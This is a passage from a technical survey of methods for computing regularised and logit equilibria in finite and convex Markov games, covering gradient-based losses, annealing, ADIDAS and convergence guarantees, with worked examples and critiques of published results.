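The same holds in polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. Gemp and colleagues deduce that if such a game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses every action, gradient descent approximates one in polynomial time, even though approximating equilibria of polymatrix games is PPAD-hard in general. They call the extra assumption relatively mild, citing a result that it holds for a quarter of the space of games with two players and two actions each. It fails in the other three quarters, which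 include the prisoner's dilemma, where the loss is constant and gradient descent therefore makes no progress.

The loss is generally not convex when three or more players interact jointly or when there is an entropy bonus. It can have saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. To see how common these are, Gemp and colleagues took several popular games with sequential moves, drew six deterministic strategies at random for each player, and studied the resulting smaller games at τ = 0.1. They searched for points where the gradient is zero, both near the paths of earlier descents and near random profiles. Points with high exploitability tended to have more directions of downward curvature, so poor local minima were less common than saddles among those points.

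### The 2023 experiments

Heat maps for the game of Chicken show the sampling bias. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The game has two pure equilibria, in which exactly one driver swerves, and a mixed one, in which each swerves with probability 2/3. Gemp and colleagues plotted the gradient bound and the expected value of sampled NashConv over all profiles at several temperatures. The maps of the gradient bound showed the mixed equilibrium at zero temperature and the pure ones at slightly higher temperatures. The maps of sampled NashConv never showed the mixed equilibrium. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected value of sampled NashConv at zero temperature is 1/3 at the mixed equilibrium and 0 at the pure ones. The comparison uses one sampled action per opponent, the setting in which sampled NashConv does worst.

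The next experiment ran stochastic gradient descent on the loss at zero temperature. The gradient of the loss is a product of averages, so estimating each average from independent samples keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. The test games were a modified version of Shapley's game (two players with three actions each), D7 from the GAMUT benchmark collection (six players with five actions each), and two versions of Blotto, in which players divide a fixed number of coins among several fields. One Blotto game had four players with 66 actions each, and the other had three players with 286 each.

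Gemp and colleagues used three other methods for comparison. Regret matching plays each action in proportion to how much more it would have earned in the past than the actions actually played. Follow-the-regularised-leader plays the strategy with the highest sum of total past payoff and a regularising bonus. ADIDAS, described below, lowers the temperature in stages. They tried a range of settings for each method and reported the best.

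Gradient descent was competitive overall and did particularly well in Shapley's game, where the loss is strongly convex. In the earlier ADIDAS experiments on the same games, regret matching had stalled or diverged in Shapley's game and diverged in D7, while follow-the-regularised-leader had stalled in D7. In Blotto, gradient descent reached a low exploitability but not zero. Gemp and colleagues computed the curvature of the loss after 10,000 steps, using exact payoffs and only directions within the simplex, and confirmed that there were saddle points. Zero temperature may also have contributed, because the loss then reaches zero only if all 66 or 286 allocations have the same payoff, which is unlikely if some are bad.

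Older solvers were not very competitive in these games. Of seven methods in Gambit, only a search through all pure profiles found any equilibrium of the four-player Blotto game within an hour, and it took 45 seconds.

The last experiment searched for equilibria of the seven-player game mentioned earlier, whose payoffs Gemp and colleagues found by trial and error. Their bandit algorithm divides the space of strategies into regions, samples the loss in each, and subdivides the promising ones. Each evaluation used ten samples. Because all seven players use the same strategy and have two actions, the search covered only one number, the probability of the first action. The experiment demonstrates the method on a loss with several minima but does not test it in many dimensions.

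### A global guarantee and its price

Gradient descent may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, whereas the bandit search comes with a guarantee. Suppose every logit equilibrium at temperature τ is isolated, in the sense that the loss curves upwards in every feasible direction around it. After T evaluations, choose one of the evaluated profiles at random. Then, with probability close to 1 − 1/w, its exploitability is at most

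w × [τ Σ_k ln m_k + C (ln T / T)^(1/(M + 4))],

where M is the total number of actions of all players and C depends on the game and the temperature.

The isolation assumption fails in games with a continuum of logit equilibria and at any temperature where two equilibria merge, as in the stag hunt when λ is about 3.59.

The rate is polynomial in T, but the exponent depends on the size of the game. With seven players and two actions each, M is 14 and the exponent is 1/18, so halving the second term takes about 262,000 times as many evaluations. The first term is also a problem. For 90 per cent confidence, w is 10, and the temperature term alone exceeds the whole payoff range of 1 unless τ is below about 0.02. At that temperature, C is more than 10¹¹ because the loss becomes extremely steep near the boundary of the simplex.

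A different bandit algorithm improves the rate to about T^(−1/4) for any number of actions, but only after an exponential number of initial evaluations. This burn-in is at least b^((dK/2)²), where d is the number of free probabilities, b is the number of parts into which the algorithm splits a region, and K measures how much of the space looks nearly optimal. In the theorem, K grows exponentially with d. Even if K were 1 and b were 3, a game with seven players would need about 700,000 initial evaluations with two actions per player, and more than 10²³ with three.

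These guarantees are therefore compatible with the PPAD-hardness of computing a Nash equilibrium, which concerns how running time grows with the size of the game. Good average performance in the experiments is also compatible with it, since hardness results describe the worst case.

### Annealing

Bandit algorithms search the whole space of profiles. Annealing instead starts at a high temperature τ, where the logit equilibrium is unique and close to uniform, and lowers τ in steps. After each step it minimises the loss again, starting from the previous solution. When this succeeds, it follows the principal branch to the limiting logit equilibrium.

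The steps have to be small enough that descent from the old solution reaches the right new one. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, 0.8 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The principal branch leads to (A,A). The table gives the probability of A on this branch. It also gives the lowest starting probability of A from which small descent steps on the projected-gradient loss reach the branch, if both players always use the same strategy.

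| τ | Probability of A on the branch | Lowest safe start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | any |
| 0.5 | 0.751 | any |
| 0.4 | 0.873 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 0.955 | 0.789 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.873 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.941 |

Each solution in the table is a safe starting point for descent at the next temperature, so cooling in these steps leads to (A,A). If τ instead drops from 1 to 0.1 in one step, descent starts at 0.545 and ends at 0.428, a logit equilibrium near the mixed Nash equilibrium. The loss there is zero, so it does not show that descent has left the path to (A,A). Each player's expected payoff is less than half of what it would be at (A,A).

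Lowering τ in small steps is not enough where the principal branch turns back towards higher temperatures, because the solution disappears there. Harris, McCallum and Harré, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, prove that in two-player games with two actions each, the logit equilibria can form only folds and cusps. At a fold two equilibria merge and vanish, and at a cusp two folds meet.

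### Following the path round a bend

*A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* describes a method that passes such turning points by treating λ as one more unknown. Gambit includes a program based on this work. At each step, the program predicts the next point from the direction of the curve, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method. The next step is longer if the corrections converge quickly and shorter if they converge slowly, by at most 10 per cent under the default setting. Step length is measured along the curve, so λ changes little in each step where strategies change rapidly with it.

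In *PAMPAC*, Aruliah, van Veen and Dubitski (2013) note that the corrections are guaranteed to converge only if the prediction steps are sufficiently small. In large systems the corrections also require the most computation, so their method adapts the step length in parallel.

Gambit's program needs the whole payoff table, which limits the size of the games it can handle. Gemp, Savani and colleagues ran it on the four-player Blotto game with 66 actions, and after 101 minutes it returned a profile with a NashConv of 0.066. ADIDAS reached a lower NashConv in about three minutes.

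### ADIDAS

ADIDAS (average deviation incentive descent with adaptive sampling) combines annealing with sampled payoffs. It starts from uniform play at τ = 100, reduces the sum of the players' regularised gains by stochastic gradient descent, and halves τ whenever its estimate of the sum falls below a threshold.

Gemp, Savani and colleagues prove that a basic version of ADIDAS with exact gradients converges to the limiting logit equilibrium if the temperature steps are small enough and the branch has no turning points. The proof does not cover sampled gradients, which are biased because the objective contains best responses. ADIDAS limits this bias by keeping τ positive, which softens the best responses, and by using a running average of each action's payoff instead of only the latest sample. The running averages clearly improved the results in the Blotto games.

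Each ADIDAS update looks up fewer than (nm)² payoffs. With seven players and 21 actions each, ADIDAS can make more than 580,000 updates before its lookups match the number of payoffs in the full table. The largest test used a game of this size, in which each player chooses one of 21 trained programs to play the board game Diplomacy for them. The payoffs are win rates, which one can only estimate by playing Diplomacy. The estimated NashConv fell below 0.03 within 100 updates, using less than 2.5 per cent of the games of Diplomacy needed to estimate every distinct payoff.

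That run used Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of Shannon entropy, so it did not follow the logit path. With no entropy bonus the strategies changed erratically, and with a fixed weight of 1 they barely moved from uniform play. The automatic schedule reached a lower NashConv than either.

### Updates that go straight to the regularised equilibrium

Some methods fix the temperature instead of tracing a path. They use the update described earlier, with new probabilities proportional to x_a^(1 − ητ) exp(ηv_a), where η is the step size. If all players apply this update to the current payoffs, the method is called independent natural policy gradient, because each player needs only their own payoffs. Adding the prediction step described earlier makes it an extragradient method.

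In two-player zero-sum games, prediction makes a large difference at low temperatures. Cen, Wei and Chi give two predictive methods. The first computes payoffs twice per step and allows a step size η of up to 1/(τ + 2A), where A is the largest payoff in absolute value. The second reuses the previous prediction, so it computes payoffs only once per step but needs a step size about half as large. Both converge linearly at the rate given earlier, 1 − ητ per step.

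In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 and the other loses 1, the first version at τ = 0.01 reduces the bound on the KL divergence from the logit equilibrium by a factor of 1,000 in about 1,400 steps. Without prediction, the same reduction takes about 69,000 steps near the equilibrium, even with the best constant step size. It takes longer because the players' adjustments make them circle the equilibrium, and the steps have to be very small for the entropy bonus to pull them inwards faster than the circling carries them out.

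The guarantee of Cen, Wei and Chi holds even if the original game has more than one Nash equilibrium, whereas earlier results for such updates required a unique one. It assumes exact expected payoffs, so it does not cover sampling noise.

*Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves linear convergence for any finite game, zero-sum or not, with payoffs between 0 and 1 if the temperature τ is more than twice the total number of actions. In the running game, this requires τ above 8, where neither action can be more than 1.13 times as likely as the other in a soft best response. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only to nearly uniform play.

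The condition is much stricter than necessary. In the running game at τ = 0.1, the update converges from nearby starting points for any η below about 1.7. Sun and colleagues also tested three players with three, four and five actions and random payoffs. For this case the theorem requires τ above 24, but about 0.1 was enough. With very little or no regularisation, play did not converge. In a ring of five players, each playing zero-sum games with two neighbours, play converged to a profile with low exploitability when τ was moderate and to a more exploitable one when τ was large.

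Convergence in potential games does not require a minimum temperature, because each small enough step raises the regularised potential and so the players cannot cycle. Cen, Chen and Chi prove convergence at every positive τ without assuming that equilibria are isolated. Their bound on the number of steps does not depend on the number of actions, except for logarithmic factors in the version for Nash equilibrium. For a given maximum of the potential, it grows at most with the square root of the number of players. The bound applies to an average over the run, so the last profile could be worse. General games have neither a potential nor the zero-sum structure, and approximating a Nash equilibrium in them is PPAD-hard even with full information, so a comparable guarantee at arbitrarily low temperatures is unlikely.

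### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on path-following focuses on stricter kinds of equilibrium. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) uses a variant of logit equilibrium to select perfect equilibria, which the ordinary logit path can miss. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) notes that in games with several moves, some variables on the logit path can go to minus infinity, and develops an entropy-based path instead.

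Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, study KLENT, a learning method for two-player zero-sum games. Each update maximises expected payoff plus α times the entropy of the new strategy, minus β times its KL divergence from the old one. The solution is the update above with τ = α and η = 1/(α + β), without a prediction step. They prove that in a game with payoff matrix R it converges linearly from nearby starting points if

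α(α + 2β) > ‖R‖²/4,

where ‖R‖ is the largest factor by which R can stretch a vector. An earlier result required αβ > ‖R‖². In matching pennies ‖R‖ is 2, so the left-hand side has to exceed 1. With β = 1, it is 1.25 at α = 0.5 and 0.69 at α = 0.3. In simulations, play converged in the first case and oscillated in the second, and the boundary between the two outcomes matched the formula.

For games of limited length in which players move in turn, Ota and colleagues prove that the method converges to a regularised equilibrium by working backwards from the final positions. The version for board games uses a neural network to estimate the value of each move and does not search ahead during training. Its average win rate over five board games reached 50 per cent after 75 million simulated moves and positions. The strongest rival, Gumbel AlphaZero, which searches ahead, needed 300 million.

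Ota and colleagues report that, after 800 million evaluations and with search allowed during matches, KLENT had an average win rate of 77 per cent and Gumbel AlphaZero 54 per cent. KLENT's advantage came mainly from Hex and small-board Go, where players have many moves available. In Animal Shogi, a small version of Japanese chess, Gumbel AlphaZero was slightly ahead. Removing either the entropy bonus or the KL penalty made learning worse. Without the entropy bonus, the win rate in Animal Shogi rose to 75 per cent and then declined as play became almost deterministic.

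These win rates are against fixed opponents, so they do not measure distance from equilibrium. In the running game, Row earns the maximum payoff of 1 by always playing U against a Column who always plays L, but Column could reduce this to 0 by switching to R. The measures reported for the other methods are closer to equilibrium conditions, but they are not all the same.

| Source | Method | What it reports |
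|---|---|---|
| Gemp and colleagues | Gradient descent on the loss | Exploitability |
| Gemp, Savani and colleagues | ADIDAS | NashConv, estimated from samples for Diplomacy |
| Gambit | Path-following | Largest gain as a share of the payoff range |
| Cen, Wei and Chi | Extragradient | KL divergence from the logit equilibrium; regularised and ordinary duality gaps |
| Sun and colleagues; Cen, Chen and Chi | Independent natural policy gradient | Regularised exploitability and exploitability |
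| Ota and colleagues | KLENT on board games | Win rate against fixed opponents |

Unlike regularised exploitability, a win rate cannot be converted into a bound on exploitability.

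## Concave utilities over long-run behaviour

The gradient bound holds for every concave utility, but in the games so far only the entropy bonus made utilities nonlinear. When players interact over many steps, they may have other concave, nonlinear goals, such as variety, resemblance to an expert's behaviour, or a limit on how often something dangerous happens. These goals depend on the overall pattern of play, so we cannot score them one step at a time.

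### States, policies and occupancy measures

In a Markov game, the players' actions affect both their current payoffs and the situation they face next. The game has a finite set of states, a starting distribution over them, and a probability for each next state given the current state and everyone's actions. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight. A policy assigns a mixed strategy to each state.

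In *Convex Markov Games*, Gemp and colleagues use an example with two states, here called A and B. Two players each choose "move" or "stay", and the state changes only if both choose "move". Play starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.95. Player 2 chooses "move" with probability 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B.

The occupancy measure records how often player i is in state s and takes action a:

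μ_i(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The occupancy of a state and action is the probability that they would occur at the last step if the game ended with probability 1 − γ after each step. When Player 1 chooses "move" half the time in both states, play is in A 65.3 per cent of the time, so each action in A has an occupancy of 0.327 and each action in B has an occupancy of 0.173.

Occupancies must satisfy flow constraints, which equate the time spent in each state with the rate of arrival there. For A, the constraint is

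μ(A, move) + μ(A, stay) = 0.025 + 0.95 × [μ(A, stay) + 0.6μ(A, move) + 0.8μ(B, move)].

The 0.025 comes from games that start in A, and the bracket covers the ways to be in A at the next step. The coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 depend on Player 2's policy. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state gives Player 1's policy.

### Convex Markov games

In an ordinary Markov game, a player's utility is the sum of the occupancies, each multiplied by a fixed reward, so it is linear in the occupancies. A convex Markov game allows any continuous utility that is concave in the player's own occupancy measure. The name refers to convex optimisation, which includes maximising a concave function under linear constraints. Gemp and colleagues study four kinds of goal.

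| Goal | Term added to expected reward |
|---|---|
| Variety | τ times the entropy of μ_i |
| Imitation | −τKL(μ_i‖reference occupancy) |
| Fairness | −(difference between the frequencies of two outcomes)² |
| Safety | −100 × (frequency of a risky action above 10 per cent) |

With such terms, the benefit of one more visit to a state depends on how often the player visits it overall. A state therefore has no fixed value that a player could calculate by working backwards, as standard methods for Markov games do.

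### Best responses and the existence of equilibrium

With Player 2's policy fixed, Player 1's feasible occupancies form a convex set. The optimal occupancies also form a convex set, because any weighted average of two maximisers of a concave function is also a maximiser.

The corresponding policies need not form a convex set. Suppose Player 1 wants to choose "move" in exactly half of all steps. One policy that achieves this always moves in A and moves with probability 0.242 in B. Another moves with probability 0.390 in A and always moves in B. Averaging these probabilities state by state gives a policy that moves in 66.8 per cent of steps. Averaging the two occupancy measures instead gives a policy that moves with probability 0.569 in A and 0.405 in B, and in exactly half of all steps overall.

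The usual existence proof for Markov games relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires convex sets of best responses. Gemp and colleagues instead use contractible sets, which can shrink continuously to a point while staying within the original set, as a crescent can but a ring cannot. The best occupancies form a convex and therefore contractible set, and converting them to policies bends this set without opening a hole in it. A 1952 theorem by Gérard Debreu then guarantees an equilibrium.

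In this equilibrium each player uses a single policy, which may randomise over actions. Older theorems guaranteed an equilibrium in which players draw their policies at random, but to learn one, a program would have to represent a distribution over a continuum of policies.

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a simpler proof that an equilibrium exists, which also covers utilities that are jointly concave in all players' occupancy measures. In an earlier example, a non-concave utility had zero gradient at the worst strategy. Utilities here are also not concave in policies, but the paper proves that the same problem cannot occur if play can start in every state. A policy is then a best response whenever no small change to it raises the player's utility to first order. Equilibria are therefore the fixed points of a continuous map that takes a gradient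 step for each player and returns to the nearest feasible policies, and Brouwer's theorem is enough to show that one exists.

The result also covers approximate equilibria, but the constant can be large. If the largest first-order improvement is ε, the true gain may be up to ε/((1 − γ)ρ), where ρ is the smallest starting probability of any state. With γ = 0.99 and four equally likely starting states, this bound is 400ε.

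Barakat and colleagues also state that some policy profile is an equilibrium from every starting state at once. This is false for some concave utilities, even with one player. Suppose the player controls the moves between two states, A and B, and wants to spend equal time in each, with γ = 0.95. The probability of leaving A must then exceed the probability of leaving B by 0.053 if the player starts in A, but must be lower by 0.053 if the player starts in B, so no policy is optimal from both states.

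### Occupancy entropy and policy entropy

The variety goal rewards the entropy of the whole occupancy measure. Write H for Shannon entropy, since S now denotes the set of states, and d(s) for the share of time in state s. Because μ_i(s, a) = d(s)π_i(a|s), where π_i is the player's policy, the logarithm splits into two parts and

H(μ_i) = H(d) + Σ_s d(s) H(π_i(·|s)).

The first term is the entropy of the states visited, and the second is the average entropy of the player's choices. The table compares uniform play in the two-state example with the policy that maximises the total.

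| | Uniform play | Highest occupancy entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "move" in A and in B | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.553, 0.396 |
| Share of time in A | 0.653 | 0.581 |
| State entropy | 0.645 | 0.680 |
| Average policy entropy | 0.693 | 0.681 |
| Occupancy entropy | 1.339 | 1.361 |

If a bonus for policy entropy were the only reward, Player 1 would play uniformly. The occupancy bonus makes Player 1 leave A more readily and B less readily, because uniform play leads to too much time in A.

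*A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) compares the two kinds of entropy for a single decision-maker. With policy entropy, the value of a state is the log-sum-exp of the values of its actions, as in the one-shot soft best response. A player can therefore respond by softmax in each state, given the values of the possible next states.

Occupancy entropy adds a reward of τ ln(1/d(s)) for each visit to state s. In the example at τ = 1, a visit to B earns 0.870 and a visit to A earns 0.543. Choices within a state still follow a softmax, but its values include these rewards, which depend on the player's behaviour in all states. The equilibrium with an occupancy bonus is therefore not a state-by-state logit equilibrium. Gonzales and colleagues, by contrast, extend their risk-averse QRE to Markov games by working backwards from the last step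 and solving for an equilibrium in each state.

*A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) shows that the problem stays convex under any non-negative weighting of the two entropies. With several players, one also has to decide whose states to count. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the joint distribution of all players' states, each player's own distribution, and a mixture of the individual ones. The joint version has good theoretical guarantees, but the mixture worked best in experiments because it led players to coordinate their exploration over short horizons.

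### The gradient bound with flow constraints

The gradient bound also applies to occupancy measures, but the feasible set now depends on the other players' policies. The projection must also remove every direction that would violate the flow constraints.

Write these constraints as Mμ_i = (1 − γ)ρ, where ρ is now the whole starting distribution. The projected gradient is

Πg = g − Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹Mg.

The inverse always exists, because the flow constraints are linearly independent when γ is below 1. With |S| states and |A_i| actions, the entropy of μ_i is at most ln(|S||A_i|), so the bound becomes

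ε_i ≤ τ ln(|S||A_i|) + √2 ‖Πg_i^τ‖.

In the two-state example, the quadratic bound is much tighter than the linear one. Under uniform play at τ = 1 with no other rewards, subtracting the mean from the gradient leaves a vector of length 0.633, and removing the direction that breaks the flow constraints shortens it to 0.441. The linear bound on Player 1's regularised gain is then 0.62, while the true gain is 0.022. The quadratic bound ‖Πg‖²/(4τ) also holds here, since it depends only on the curvature of entropy, and it equals 0.049.

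Gemp and colleagues minimise the sum of the squared projected gradients while lowering τ. They store the policies as unconstrained numbers, convert them to probabilities with a softmax, compute the occupancy measures and projected gradients, and apply automatic differentiation to the whole calculation. The players' policies can change independently, whereas their occupancy measures constrain one another. The method lacks three advantages it had in finite games.

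The first is unbiased sampling, which relied on a fixed projection. In a Markov game, M contains transition probabilities that depend on the other players' policies. Errors in estimating these probabilities bias the result because the formula takes an inverse, and averaging does not generally commute with inversion. The method therefore assumes known transition probabilities and updates all players centrally.

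Annealing also lacks an easy starting point with these utilities. In finite games it can start from uniform play, which maximises everyone's entropy. Here the total entropy is still concave in the occupancy measures, but the set of measures that the players can produce together is not convex, so finding the profile with the highest entropy can be hard. In the two-state example, if both players always move in A and never in B, they spend 2.5 per cent of the time in A. If neither ever moves, they spend 50 per cent of the time there. Averaging these occupancies puts them in A 26.25 per cent of the time, with each player choosing "move" on one visit in 21. But if they choose independently at that rate, both move on only one visit in 441 and they spend 48 per cent of the time in A, so the average is not feasible.

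Convergence is not guaranteed. The loss is not convex, and computing equilibria is at least as hard as in ordinary Markov games, where it is PPAD-hard.

### Pathfinding and repeated games

All experiments use γ = 0.99. In the pathfinding game, two players on a grid have to pass through a narrow doorway and reach their goals at the same time. Each player receives a reward of 100 for success and −0.01 for any other step. After a million iterations, each player's utility was 24.5 and exploitability was 1.7, about 7 per cent of the utility. In the final policies, one player steps aside after the doorway, although the remaining entropy bonus causes an unnecessary detour.

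In the next experiments, players repeat a small game many times, and the state is the last round's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2/3 and mutual defection 1/3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The table gives the probability of cooperating after each outcome for three policies. One comes from annealing an entropy bonus, one from human players in experiments by Julian Romero and Yaroslav Rosokha, and one from annealing a KL penalty towards the human players' occupancy measure.

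| Last round (own action, other's action) | Entropy bonus | People | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Defect, defect | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Payoff per round | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The policy from the entropy bonus earns 0.47 per player, compared with 0.33 for mutual defection. It is close to an equilibrium because the opponent can do little to improve their payoff. Based on the rounded probabilities, an opponent earns 0.473 by always cooperating and 0.470 by always defecting. Some well-known strategies earn more when both players use them. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, earns 0.5, and win-stay, lose-shift earns 0.67.

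Alternating gradient steps between the players led to mutual defection, as did sgamesolver, a package of path-following methods for Markov games. Gemp and colleagues attribute their different result to occupancy entropy. At high temperatures it makes players visit every state, including mutual cooperation, which has a lasting effect on which equilibrium they reach.

That explanation seems incomplete. In this game uniform play visits all four states about equally often, so policy entropy leads to the same exploration at high temperatures. If the opponent ignores the last round, an action has the same consequences whatever happened in that round, so the soft best response ignores it too, even with an occupancy bonus. A memoryless regularised equilibrium therefore exists at every temperature, and it approaches mutual defection as τ falls. The annealing schedule divided τ by ten every 1,000 steps,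 and these large drops may have moved the program away from that path of equilibria.

In a three-player public goods game, the method again found a policy that rewards cooperation. Players were more likely to contribute if the others had just done so, and each earned 0.03 rather than the 0 earned by never contributing. The third game was the El Farol bar problem, in which going to the bar is better than staying at home unless all three players go. The method found an equilibrium without memory, in which each player goes with probability 0.707. Direct minimisation of exploitability crashed in all three games because of numerical errors.

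The policy trained with the KL penalty stays fairly close to human play and has an exploitability of 0.00014 from every starting state. Gemp and colleagues give 0.47 for the human policy, but the probabilities in the table do not support that figure if payoffs are averages per round. The best reply to the human policy is to always cooperate, which earns 0.51 instead of 0.46. By this calculation, annealing reduced exploitability by a factor of a few hundred rather than several thousand.

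### Fairness and safety

In the Bach-Stravinsky game, two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If they attend together, the player whose favourite it is gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they attend separately, both get nothing. Gemp and colleagues penalised the squared difference between how often the players attended one concert together and how often they attended the other together. They minimised the loss at zero temperature from ten random starting points. In every run, both players ended up choosing their own favourite 60 per cent of the time, regardless of past play. Exploitability was at most 0.000025, and the two frequencies of joint attendance differed by at most 0.0000214.

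The outcome is the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game, which is fair but inefficient. The players miss each other 52 per cent of the time and earn 1.2 each on average. Taking turns between the concerts would be just as fair and earn them 2.5 each. The method could hardly find that solution, because at zero temperature the loss is positive wherever a player's alternatives are strictly worse.

In the safety experiment, two robots collect packages at a shared pickup point and deliver them to separate places. They can move slowly or fast, and moving fast is dangerous when both are at the pickup point. Each robot incurs a penalty if it does this in more than 10 per cent of all steps. When both were at the pickup point, the robots moved fast 69 per cent of the time without the penalty and 42 per cent with it. Exploitability with the penalty was at most 0.034.

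Under the published transition rules, both robots are at the pickup point in about a fifth of all steps. The penalty therefore reduces each robot's dangerous moves from about 15 to 8.5 per cent of all steps, which is within the limit. However, the published code has an error in the case where one robot moves fast and the other slowly at the pickup point. It gives the outcomes in which at least one robot leaves a total probability of 1.2, and gives both staying a probability of −0.2. The fall from 69 to 42 per cent illustrates the effect of the penalty, but the exact figures depend on probabilities that no warehouse could have.

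### Convergence guarantees for two classes of game

The first convergence guarantees for convex Markov games cover two-player zero-sum games. Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, use the fact that a utility can be concave in occupancies without being concave in policies. They subtract a small multiple of the squared length of one player's occupancy measure from that player's utility. This makes the player's best response unique and keeps it from jumping when the opponent's policy changes, much as an entropy bonus does in a finite game. The opponent can then improve by gradient steps.

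In one version of the method, the first player takes many gradient steps for each step of the opponent. In the other, the players alternate single steps of different sizes. The number of iterations needed for an ε-Nash equilibrium grows at most like ε^(−5.5) in the first version and ε^(−6) in the second, so halving ε multiplies the bounds by about 45 and 64. The bounds are polynomial in the number of states and actions. The players can estimate their gradients from sampled play and need not reveal their policies to each other.

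Kalogiannis and colleagues tested both versions on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that is worse than the other three. Over 100 random starts, exploitability fell to a small positive level. A larger weight on the added term gave faster convergence but left the final policies more exploitable.

The second class is potential games, which include games where all players share the same utility. Barakat and colleagues prove that simultaneous gradient steps reduce the average exploitability over a run to ε in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². If the players must estimate gradients, the number of samples grows like 1/ε⁴ with a simulator that can start from any state, and like 1/ε⁵ if they can learn only from ordinary play. These rates ignore logarithmic factors. The method needs no regularisation, and the bound on iterations depends on the sum of the players' numbers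 of actions rather than their product. Neither guarantee covers the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an entropy bonus for each player. That game is not zero-sum, and once players can respond to the last round, it is not in general a potential game.
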